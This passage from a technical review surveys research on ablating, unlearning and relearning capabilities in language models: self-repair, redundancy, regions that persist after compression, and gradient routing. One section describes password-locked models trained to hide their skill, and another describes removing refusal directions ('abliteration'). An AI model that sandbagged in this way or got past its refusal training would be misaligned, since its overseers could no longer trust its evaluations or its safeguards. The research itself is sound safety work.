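The total effect of removing a part was often much smaller than the part's direct effect on the output. The two would be equal if nothing else changed, and the total effect would be larger if the removal also broke later layers. In some cases, the attention heads in a later layer contributed more than usual. Later MLP blocks, which often lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

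Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads in several families of models and measured the effect on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit minus the fall in that logit when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers were repaired to some extent, but rarely in full. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and removing a head sometimes raised the logit.

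Some of this repair doesn't come from any other head or neuron. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges whatever is left. If S′ is the new size, and no later part responds, then

change in logit ≈ (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect.

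Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in size offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, though they treat this as a rough guide.

Neurons that counteract the head account for another share of the repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, when one particular head had its strongest effects, the top repairing neuron often made up for at least 10% of the loss. But different neurons make the repair on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the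 tokens examined, so deleting a short, fixed list of neurons probably wouldn't prevent the repair.

### Backups or released brakes?

These opposing neurons seem to compensate by opposing less, rather than by switching on as backups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this explains self-repair in general. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer, measured by replacing those neurons' values with the ones they have on a matching statement with the opposite answer.

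They then varied the strength λ of these neurons' signal. At λ = 1 it is normal, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. A backup that waits for a failure should contribute nothing extra at first and then switch on. Instead, the contribution E of a typical later unit followed a roughly straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the unit contributes when the signal is neutral. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope γ that differed reliably from zero, and in 52 of these it was negative. A unit with a negative slope pulls against the main neurons whenever they are active, and pulls less when they weaken. The same analysis of GPT-2 small covered ten heads that could respond to the removal. Seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights of this kind.

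This is good evidence that much apparent repair is opposition that was already there, but it doesn't show that all of it is. In the four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, and only units whose weights link them to words such as "true" and "false". They also averaged over hundreds of statements, so the result could look like a smooth line even if a backup switched on at a different signal strength for each statement.

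This kind of opposition is also common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly cancel the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means the directions are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction.

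The distinction matters for hooks because a component that compensates only by suppressing the skill less can restore no more than it was suppressing, while a backup component might restore the whole skill.

### Larger models may repair less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how self-repair changes with model size. They used six Pythia models with 0.41 to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. The task was again to choose between "Mary" and "John". They disabled heads that retrieve the right name and split the result exactly:

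loss at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − change in other parts − rescaling.

Suppression heads lower the score of the name the model is about to give, so they are brakes in the sense above. Removing the same number of heads affects some models more than others, so the removal was adjusted to take away about 0.8 logits in each. A second version of the experiment also held the main backup and suppression heads at their normal outputs to block the repair.

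| Model | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with repair blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models made up for all of the damage and slightly more, while the three larger ones lost 54% to 68% of the contribution removed. The change in compensation looks more like a sudden drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights than a steady decline.

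The larger models have less suppression to release. Suppression reduces the right answer's lead by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest. The last column shows that the larger models still have protective responses, but these are spread across more heads. One head supplied at least 90% of the helpful response from attention heads in the 1B model, while it took 34 heads to reach that share in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some of the changes cancel each other out, but they haven't tested this.

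If the trend holds, removal may work better in larger models. But the experiment covers one artificial task and models of up to 12 billion weights. It also measures the share of a small injury that the network fails to repair, not whether the skill disappears. The 12B model normally scores the right name 4.3 logits above the wrong one, so it still usually answers correctly when that lead shrinks by 0.58. The 70% repair in McGrath and colleagues' 7B model suggests that size isn't the only factor, although they disabled whole layers of heads and tested recall of facts.

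### Skills spread over many heads

A skill can also survive the removal of some attention heads because many heads contribute to it. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) measured copying by how much a model's predictions improved when it read the same 128 random tokens a second time. For each model, Wang picked the five heads whose attention looked most like copying. Without running the model, Wang also grouped heads by how strongly their weights connect them, then took the group with the most copying heads. The ablations replaced each selected head's output with its average.

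| Model | Heads in the group | Copying lost: five heads | Copying lost: rest of the group | Copying lost: whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 61% | 73% | 95% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 5% | 75% | 93% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 4% | 102% | 109% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41% | 97% | 97% |

("Rest of the group" leaves out the five heads. Losses above 100% mean that the repeated text became harder to predict than the original.)

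GPT-2 medium comes closest to the example with P and Q. Removing the five heads that look most responsible for copying barely reduces it, but removing the whole group nearly eliminates it. Removing random groups of the same size reduces copying by about 2%. This result suggests that other parts can make up for the loss of copying heads, at least in some models, contrary to Rushing and Nanda's impression.

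However, the effective groups aren't small. The one in Pythia-2.8B contains 43% of the model's heads, though a much smaller group might be enough, since the method doesn't minimize group size. Removing the group from GPT-2 large also multiplies perplexity on ordinary text by about 120, which is closer to collapse than to the loss of one skill.

Redundant parts can still fail together if they all use the same channel. Wang also deleted two directions from the residual stream at every layer, chosen because many heads read from and write to them and because they carry information about position. This removed 82% to 96% of copying in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. Much else depends on the two chosen directions too, so perplexity rose about fivefold in GPT-2 small and about 5,000-fold in Pythia-6.9B.

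Redundancy varies by model and task. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines heads that make vision-language models answer from prior knowledge instead of the image. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but 85.5% of those changes couldn't be produced by removing just one head. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, identifies three heads that can substitute for one another.

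Some evidence suggests that networks don't always have a ready-made backup for a circuit that is removed. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the circuit that several models use to represent whether something is alive, and then searching for a second one. The search found no strong, compact backup, though it could have missed one spread over many connections.

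### Removing whole layers

Networks depend on some layers much more than others. In their 2019 paper *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer took trained image classifiers and reset one layer at a time to the values it had before training. Resetting some layers barely reduced accuracy, while resetting others ruined the classifier.

Wang and colleagues found that the language model GPT-2 small still chose the right name when they disabled any single MLP block except the first, but not when they disabled all the blocks after the first. In the 2024 paper *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues deleted runs of consecutive layers from open language models and briefly retrained what remained. Scores on question-answering tests fell little until they had removed a large fraction of the layers, up to half in some models.

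None of these experiments identified a layer that controls only one capability. The layers that a model can't work without seem to serve general functions. McGrath and colleagues found that disabling attention in an early layer greatly reduced the logit of the right answer, even though early layers add almost nothing to it directly. Presumably the later layers depend on their output. But the experiments mostly measured one task or a narrow range of tasks, so they could easily have missed a layer that matters much more for code, for example, than for anything else.

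### What training does to redundancy

One source of redundancy is dropout, a training method that sets a random selection of activations to zero at each step. If a skill depends on one part that is dropped in 10% of steps, the skill fails in 10% of steps. If either of two such parts can do the job, and they are dropped independently, it fails in only 1%, so a duplicate lowers the average training loss. LayerDrop applies the same idea to whole layers. Fan, Grave and Joulin, who introduced it in 2019, skipped random layers during training and could later remove layers from the trained network with limited loss of performance and no further training.

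Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Dropout can't be the only cause of self-repair, because McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would have an effect similar to dropout's.

Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, in which the residual stream holds a draft answer and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. If an early head fails to supply the name, the error remains and a later head can correct it. Backup heads would then be performing their normal function. As evidence for this, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small also move names in other kinds of text when nothing is missing. However, some steps seem to rely on dedicated heads that later layers couldn't easily replace.

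Dropout may discourage some kinds of compensation. GPT-2 and Phi were the only model families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no cancelling between neighbouring layers, and they suggest that dropout in those models may be the reason. A layer can't depend on a neighbour's correction if dropout might remove it. But the families also differ in other ways, so settling the question would require training models that are identical except for dropout.

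Further training can also change how well a model copes with losing a part. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracks one name-mover head while a model is trained further on the task of choosing between names. Self-repair of that head grew steadily for a time before its behaviour changed abruptly. This result covers only one head, but it suggests that training a model to be better at a skill could also make the skill harder to remove.

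Adversarial training exposes a model to inputs or internal disturbances designed to make it fail. Studies of refusal give mixed evidence on whether this spreads a behaviour over more of the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas et al., 2025) examined a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned to refuse harmful requests while researchers disturbed its internal activity. Refusal had become more concentrated, and two directions in that activity accounted for about three quarters of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The model resisted attacks that used refusal directions from other models but was more vulnerable to removal of its own.

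A simpler defence had the opposite effect. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, also from 2025, Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models to give a detailed explanation before refusing, which spreads the refusal signal over more of the response. Removing the refusal direction largely stopped ordinary versions from refusing harmful requests, but the retrained models still refused most of them. Both studies concern a disposition rather than a skill such as arithmetic or coding, which might respond differently to the same training.

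## What happens when the model is changed or trained further

Two of the four requirements for a hook concern what happens when users compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware or train it further. One is that the part still carries the capability after the model has changed, so that deleting it then would still disable the capability. The other is that the capability does not come back when someone deletes the part first and trains the model afterwards. The evidence so far is fairly favourable to hooks on the first requirement and mostly unfavourable on the second.

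### A coding region that still works after compression

The most direct test of the first question concerns coding. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, located the weights that matter for code in three open models, changed the models, and then deleted the weights at the same coordinates. They scored each weight by

importance = Σ |weight × summed gradient|,

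with one term for each programming language in a collection of code. As in Han and colleagues' search for neurons, multiplying by a gradient gives an estimate of what a change would do, in this case how much setting the weight to zero would affect the model's prediction error. Take an invented weight of 0.5 whose gradients add up to 0.02 on Java and −0.04 on C. Its score is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. Opposite effects cancel within a language but not between languages.

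Kum and colleagues computed this score on code in ten programming languages and on Wikipedia articles in six human languages. As Christ and colleagues did for maths, they kept only the weights that were in the top k% for code but not for general text. In Llama-3.1-8B with k = 0.5, this discards about a third of the top coding weights and leaves about 24 million of the roughly 7 billion weights in the model's layers.

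For each region they built a matched control, with the same number of weights from each matrix and the same spread of sizes, but none of the same weights. They measured coding with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and kept Python out of the code they used for the search. These are the results for k = 0.5, before any change to the models:

| Model | Weights deleted | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
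|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.3 |
| | Coding region | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.3 |
| | Control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.3 |
| | Coding region | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.8 |
| | Control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.3 |
| | Coding region | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.5 |
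| | Control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.9 |

All three models lose their coding ability completely, a larger loss than Bair and colleagues produced in Llama-3.1-8B by removing five heads. But the region in that model is far from selective, because deleting it also lowers the score on school-level maths by 63.5 points, compared with 7 for the control. Kum and colleagues therefore call their regions code-biased rather than code-exclusive. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and code share many neurons.

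Like the coding heads that Bair and colleagues removed, part of the coding region might be used for long, well-formed writing in general, which HellaSwag doesn't test. The best evidence against this comes from the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B. Without its coding region, it solves none of the Python problems but still gets 55.5% of the maths problems right, so it can evidently still write out a solution in steps.

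#### Twenty-one changed models

Kum and colleagues then tested whether the region found in one version of a model still works in another. They changed each of the three models in seven ways:

- Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. They used three methods that round weights to 4 bits.
- Pruning, which sets weights that seem unimportant to zero. They used three methods, each removing 30% of the weights.
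- LoRA training on 500 general instruction-following examples.

In all 21 cases, deleting the old region reduced the HumanEval score to zero or close to it. Mistral-7B with LoRA kept the most, at just under a tenth of its score. Deleting the matched controls left between 61% and 115% of the score. Pruning had left the region mostly intact, with at most 3.4% of its weights at zero before the deletion.

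For the three LoRA pairs, Kum and colleagues found the region in a fully fine-tuned copy of the model, then deleted it from a second copy trained with LoRA on the same examples. Neither copy was trained from the other, so this doesn't quite test whether a region found before further training can still be used to disable the capability afterward.

A new search of the changed model often picks different weights. When Kum and colleagues repeated the search on an unchanged model with a different sample of text, the new list of weights contained at least 92.7% of the old one on average. After a change to the model, it contained 22% to 73%, with a median of about 60%. This lower overlap alone does not show that the coding region has moved or that the old one is useless.

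To find out why it wasn't, they deleted three groups of weights separately: those on both lists, those only on the old list, and those only on the new one. Deleting the weights on both lists did the most damage in 20 of 21 cases, even when there were fewer of them. In Llama-3.2-3B after one kind of quantization, the coding score was 48.8% before any deletion. It fell to 0.6% when the 4.2 million shared weights were deleted, to 18.9% when the 6.1 million that had dropped off the list were deleted, and to 33.5% when the 5.8 million new ones were deleted. The other groups still matter, because deleting the shared weights alone took the score to exactly zero in only four cases.

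The exception is Llama-3.1-8B after the simplest kind of pruning, which removes the smallest weights. There, deleting the shared weights left a coding score of 22.6%, while deleting the new ones left 6.1%. Compression itself also damaged this model the most, lowering its maths score from 81.5% to 42.5% and raising its perplexity from 8.3 to 14.4. The search reselected only 22% of the old region, the lowest share of all. One case can't establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if a region stays in place only while the changes are mild.

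Most of the changes were mild. Five hundred examples is very little training, and 30% pruning and 4-bit rounding are designed to preserve a model's abilities. Each result also comes from a single run. Kum and colleagues never tried to train the coding skill back after deleting the region, so their experiment bears on the third demand on a hook but doesn't test the fourth.

### Training that reuses the same heads

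Heavier training can leave a mechanism in place too. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The model reads a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", with seven boxes in all, and then has to complete "Box F contains the". They traced the answer back through the network and found 72 attention heads in four groups, which work in sequence:

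1. Heads at the earlier mention of the box label collect information about that part of the list.
2. Heads at the label in the question pick this information up.
3. A third group carries it to the last word.
4. The last group uses it to attend to the right object, whose name the model then gives.

The information passed along turned out to be the position of the right box in the list, rather than its label or its contents.

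Prakash and colleagues then took three models that they or others had made by training Llama-7B further. They kept the same 72 heads and all the MLP blocks working, and replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their means.

| Model | Further training | All heads | 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
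| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 0% or 1%, and guessing among the seven boxes would score 14%. In the two arithmetic models, the old heads did better than they had in the original model. Copying their activity from a trained model into Llama-7B also improved Llama-7B's answers. So training seems to have mostly improved a mechanism that was already there.

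Further training also added to that mechanism. When Prakash and colleagues repeated their search in the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, roughly a superset of the original 72. A developer with the old list would be missing more than half of the heads. The experiment shows that the old heads are nearly sufficient, but not that they are necessary, since the new heads might partly compensate if the old ones were removed. Kum and colleagues tested removal directly, but after much lighter training.

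### Pruned concepts that come back

Deleting the part before further training is a harder test, because training can rebuild the skill with whatever remains. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, an early and often-cited example, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small language models to label names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, zeroed the top half, and trained the models on the task again.

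In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, the pruning cut the labelling score (F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) from 0.937 to 0.034. The score recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight. Place-name neurons were most common in the last layer before pruning and two layers earlier after retraining. Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before. For example, one neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese" after two passes.

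This is good evidence that a network can move a concept, but it is weaker evidence about hooks than its reputation suggests, because half of the neurons isn't a small part. The ranking also failed to find the important neurons in one of the models, DistilGPT2. Removing the place-name neurons there lowered the score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half of the neurons lowered it to 0.219.

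The speed of the recovery is also hard to interpret. It took two training passes, only one fewer than the three Lo and colleagues had needed to teach DistilBERT the task in the first place.

### When training only has to open a lock

Recovery can be far faster if the network still contains the whole skill but something stops it from being used. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models like this on purpose. They trained a strong model to give its best answer when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model. For coding, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion.

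On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, training the locked models without the password on a single good worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Training on one easily recognised subset of problems also unlocked performance on the other problems, and training could even unlock skills hidden behind a different password.

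Recovery was weaker when the examples were poor. A locked model trained on a mediocre model's answers performed better than that model, but worse than it performed with the password, however many examples it received. When Greenblatt and colleagues had only poor examples but could score answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the hidden ability, provided the examples weren't too poor. Locking therefore still gives some protection to a skill that outsiders can neither demonstrate nor recognise.

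Unlike an ablation, a password lock is guaranteed to leave the skill in the model. But the experiment suggests that one good example might be enough to replace a component that only triggers a procedure stored elsewhere. If coding returned to Kum and colleagues' models that quickly, the removed regions would probably control the use of the skill rather than store it.

### Forgetting is slower than it looks

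Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally hide an ability in much the same way. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language whose rules they knew completely. Each sentence starts from one symbol, which expands into two, then four, and so on up to 16. Every symbol can expand in any of six interchangeable ways, like synonyms. The researchers then trained the models further on sentences that used only three of the six.

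The model quickly stopped using the other three synonyms, but for a long time it could still read them. When Luo and colleagues replaced part of a sentence with a dropped synonym, the model's internal activity hardly changed, and it still predicted the next symbol well. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two kinds of forgetting also depend differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step:

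time to stop using a rule ∝ 1/η

time to lose its representation ∝ 1/η²

The model stops using a rule because the training data push it steadily in that direction. At learning rate η, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps, so the time needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η. The representation of the rule fades because random errors in the steps add up. These errors partly cancel, so the distance grows only as η√t, and the time needed is proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time until the model stops using the rule but quadruples the time until it loses the representation. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, speeds up this loss, and a penalty for moving away from the original weights delays or prevents it.

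Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in a model they trained on two human languages and then on only one of them. Someone who judges such a model by its writing would think it had lost the other language long before it actually had.

Deliberate unlearning can be shallow in the same sense. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on the same inputs before and after unlearning. The activity barely changed in the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. The model seems to process the sensitive text much as it did before unlearning until shortly before it answers.

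### Why unrelated training can undo an erasure

A model can also recover unlearned material from training data that doesn't contain it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using two-layer networks small enough to read the knowledge directly from the weights. Each network learned to recognise several combinations of inputs, such as "x6 and x15 and x11 and x10 are all on", with each combination standing for a concept.

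They erased one combination in three ways. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on it. The task-vector method trains a copy to do better on it and then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only data without the erased combination. They then trained the results further and counted the passes through the data until the network again recognised at least 80% of cases:

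| Erasure method | Trained on the erased combination | Trained on all combinations | Trained only on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | Never | Never |

(The figures are medians, and "never" means not within 60 passes.)

The first two methods had barely altered the network. The weights that encoded the combination pointed in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine distance of at most 0.017, where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. After distillation the distance was about 1. The new network's structure had formed around the remaining combinations, and the missing one couldn't easily be added, even when the training data included it.

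Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for why training on unrelated data restores an erased concept. The erasure might be so slight that any disturbance could undo it by chance, or training might push the weights back. They compared the change that erasure made to each neuron's weights with the change that later training made. Between 96% and 100% of the later change lay along the same line as the erasure, compared with an average of about 42% for four weights moving in a random direction. They conclude that training reverses the erasure, because the erased concept shares features with other concepts and improving those features restores it.

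The comparison may make the evidence look stronger than it is. The inputs in a combination all play the same role in this task, so training may tend to move their weights up or down together, and any two such changes would lie nearly along one line. The changes also lined up this way for combinations that nobody had erased. The network had only two layers, so the result may not carry over to a language model. The recovery times and the contrast with distillation are firmer results.

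#### Sentence form matters more than topic

Researchers had mostly attributed this kind of relearning in language models to similarity of topic, expecting text about wizards, for example, to revive knowledge of Harry Potter. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the main evidence: the datasets closest in topic were also larger, so models trained on them for more steps. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the difference disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text revived the forgotten answers about as well as text about the books.

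They suspected the form of the sentences instead, and tested this with TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. A model first learns about all the authors and then unlearns ten of them. Yoon and colleagues focused on questions of the form "What is the full name of the author born in…?" and trained the unlearned model on one of two sets:

- other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born
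- the same kind of question about different authors.

The researchers measured the similarity of two sentences by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. The second set scored 0.45 for similarity to the forgotten questions, and the first scored 0.23. The second set revived more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set revived none, while the second revived names within a few updates.

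The reason seems to be that unlearning made the stock phrase that opens an answer ("The full name of the author is…") much less likely, but had a smaller effect on the name that follows. Once the model relearns the phrase from questions about other people, it can supply the name again.

Based on this explanation, Yoon and colleagues had another model paraphrase the questions before the unlearning, so that no single phrasing could absorb the effect. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, none of the forgotten names came back. The model also retained more information about the authors it was supposed to keep, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16, though that is still poor.

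It is unclear whether any of this applies to a capability that a model acquired during its original training. The model learned about TOFU's fictional authors through brief fine-tuning shortly before the unlearning, but a dangerous skill usually wouldn't be learned that way. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of why training on harmless but related text can revive knowledge. In this theory, updates on one kind of text also affect how the model handles another, depending on how strongly the two are coupled in the network. The theory covers only knowledge that came from fine-tuning.

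### Rounding the weights

Some models recover unlearned knowledge without any training at all, when someone compresses them. *QUAIL* (2026) explains how this can happen. Quantization to N bits divides the range of the weights into steps of size

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ 2ᴺ

and moves each weight to the nearest step. If unlearning has changed a weight by much less than Δ, the old and new values will usually round to the same number, and the change is gone.

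Suppose the weights range from −0.8 to 0.8 and unlearning moves one of them from 0.212 to 0.208. With 4 bits the step is 0.1, and both values round to 0.2. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and they round to 0.2125 and 0.20625, so the change remains.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) used LoRA to make an 8-billion-weight model unlearn part of TOFU, then simulated rounding the added LoRA weights to 4 bits. The rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 2.8% to 26.2% with gradient ascent, and from 0.8% to 15.1% with the method that had produced the most thorough forgetting. Accuracy was around 60% with methods that failed to unlearn anything, so the recovery was substantial but partial. Accuracy on the questions the model was still meant to answer hardly changed.

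Khan and Sohel's claim that 8-bit rounding is harmless is harder to accept. Every method scored zero on the forgotten questions after 8-bit rounding, even those that had scored around 60% before. Harmless rounding wouldn't erase knowledge that the model still had, so the 8-bit simulation probably damaged the model in some other way. The 4-bit effect disappeared when they merged the LoRA weights into the model before rounding everything to 4 bits.

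Other results conflict. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding brought back some of the knowledge after every gradient-based method tested, with gaps of 0.06 to 0.07. *KUDA* (2026), whose method alters the model's internal representations, finds no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. Whether the knowledge returns presumably depends on how far each method moves the weights.

If that is right, changing a few weights a lot should last better than changing many weights a little, as *Forgetting That Sticks* argues. A change of fixed overall length spread evenly over d weights moves each one by an amount proportional to 1/√d. Confining the change to a small set C moves each weight in that set √(d/|C|) times as far, which is ten times as far if C contains 1% of the weights. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026)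 likewise reports considerable robustness gains from perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights.

Khan and Sohel tried to get the same robustness by simulating rounding while training the model to forget. This kept accuracy on the forgotten questions below 5% at every precision, but accuracy on the questions the model was meant to keep answering was only about 4.5%, compared with 52.1% under plain gradient ascent.

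Deleting a part should be fairly safe from this problem. A weight set to zero rounds to the step nearest zero, so it can regain its old value only if that value was close to zero. Kum and colleagues rounded first and deleted afterwards, so they didn't test deleting before rounding.

### Removing the capability again after training

A company could try removing a capability again each time training brings it back. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* with an unlearning method called K-FADE. It looks for the change in the weights that most reduces the probability of the unwanted text for a given disturbance to everything else. In Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%.

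McKinney and colleagues found that only 200 steps of further training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, both with their own method, K-FADE, and with the two others they tested. They conclude that K-FADE isn't an effective defence for models whose weights are public. It did resist training on general Wikipedia text better than the other two methods.

They then added the original unlearning change to the retrained model:

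new weights = retrained weights + (unlearned weights − original weights).

If further training restores a capability that unlearning had removed, the company can apply the original weight changes again. For example, if unlearning had lowered a weight from 0.50 to 0.42 and the retrained model had it at 0.55, subtracting the same 0.08 would give 0.47. This takes very little computation because the company has already saved the difference. Reapplying the changes lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions again, even in models that had trained directly on the material they were supposed to forget. The removal was weaker the second time, but K-FADE's changes worked better than those of the other methods.

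The same idea looks less promising for a deleted part. If someone trains a model while the part is missing, and other neurons take over its job as they did in Lo and colleagues' experiment, there is nothing left to delete. The company would have to let customers train the intact model and then delete the part afterwards. That is closer to the order Kum and colleagues tested, and the training would not favor moving the skill to other neurons unless a customer trained the model specifically to work without the part.

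A few unlearning methods come close to matching a model that never had the knowledge. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with one trained without the forgotten data, and trains all of them on a tenth of that data. It tracks how short a prompt can make the model reproduce the rest of an answer. Less of the forgotten text was recoverable with every method when weight updates treated each matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every entry separately, and the best method stayed close to the model originally trained without that text. However, the experiment measures memorised answers, and a skill such as coding can return through examples that look nothing like the ones a model first learned from.

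## Training a network so that a capability can be removed

In the experiments described so far, researchers searched a finished model for parts that a capability depended on. They could instead choose a part in advance and train the network so that the capability ends up there, which would make the search unnecessary. If the rest of the network never learned the capability, deleting that part would remove the capability itself and not just a trigger for it.

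The main technique for making a capability removable is gradient routing, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). It controls which text updates which weights. In the forward pass of an ordinary training step, the network predicts the next token at every position, and the program computes the loss, which is the natural logarithm of the perplexity. A lower loss means better predictions. In the backward pass, the program computes each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

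Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and blocks parts of the backward pass. Where a layer outputs a, Cloud and colleagues substitute

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to a, so the prediction doesn't change. If the mask m is 1, the weights that produced a learn from the example as usual, and if m is 0, they don't. By setting m differently for different text and different neurons, a developer can choose what the network learns where.

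### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues first tried this with a single word. In most layers of a model with 303 million weights, they let the token "California" update only one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, "California" was the token most closely aligned with that coordinate, followed by variants of the word and then by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and other related places. They had not routed those other names, so the coordinate had picked up a broader concept than the one they had labeled.

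They then tried to remove a topic from a very small model trained on children's stories. The target stories, 20% of the data, were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added extra neurons to some layers, slowed or reversed the learning of the original neurons on chosen words in the target stories, and deleted the extra neurons at the end. Data filtering, the obvious alternative, leaves the target stories out of the training data. When every target story had a label, filtering was the most robust method, because its models were the slowest to improve at forest stories when later trained on 64 of them. Gradient routing did about as well as the unlearning method RMU once Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage from routing. But when some target stories had no label, gradient routing beat filtering.

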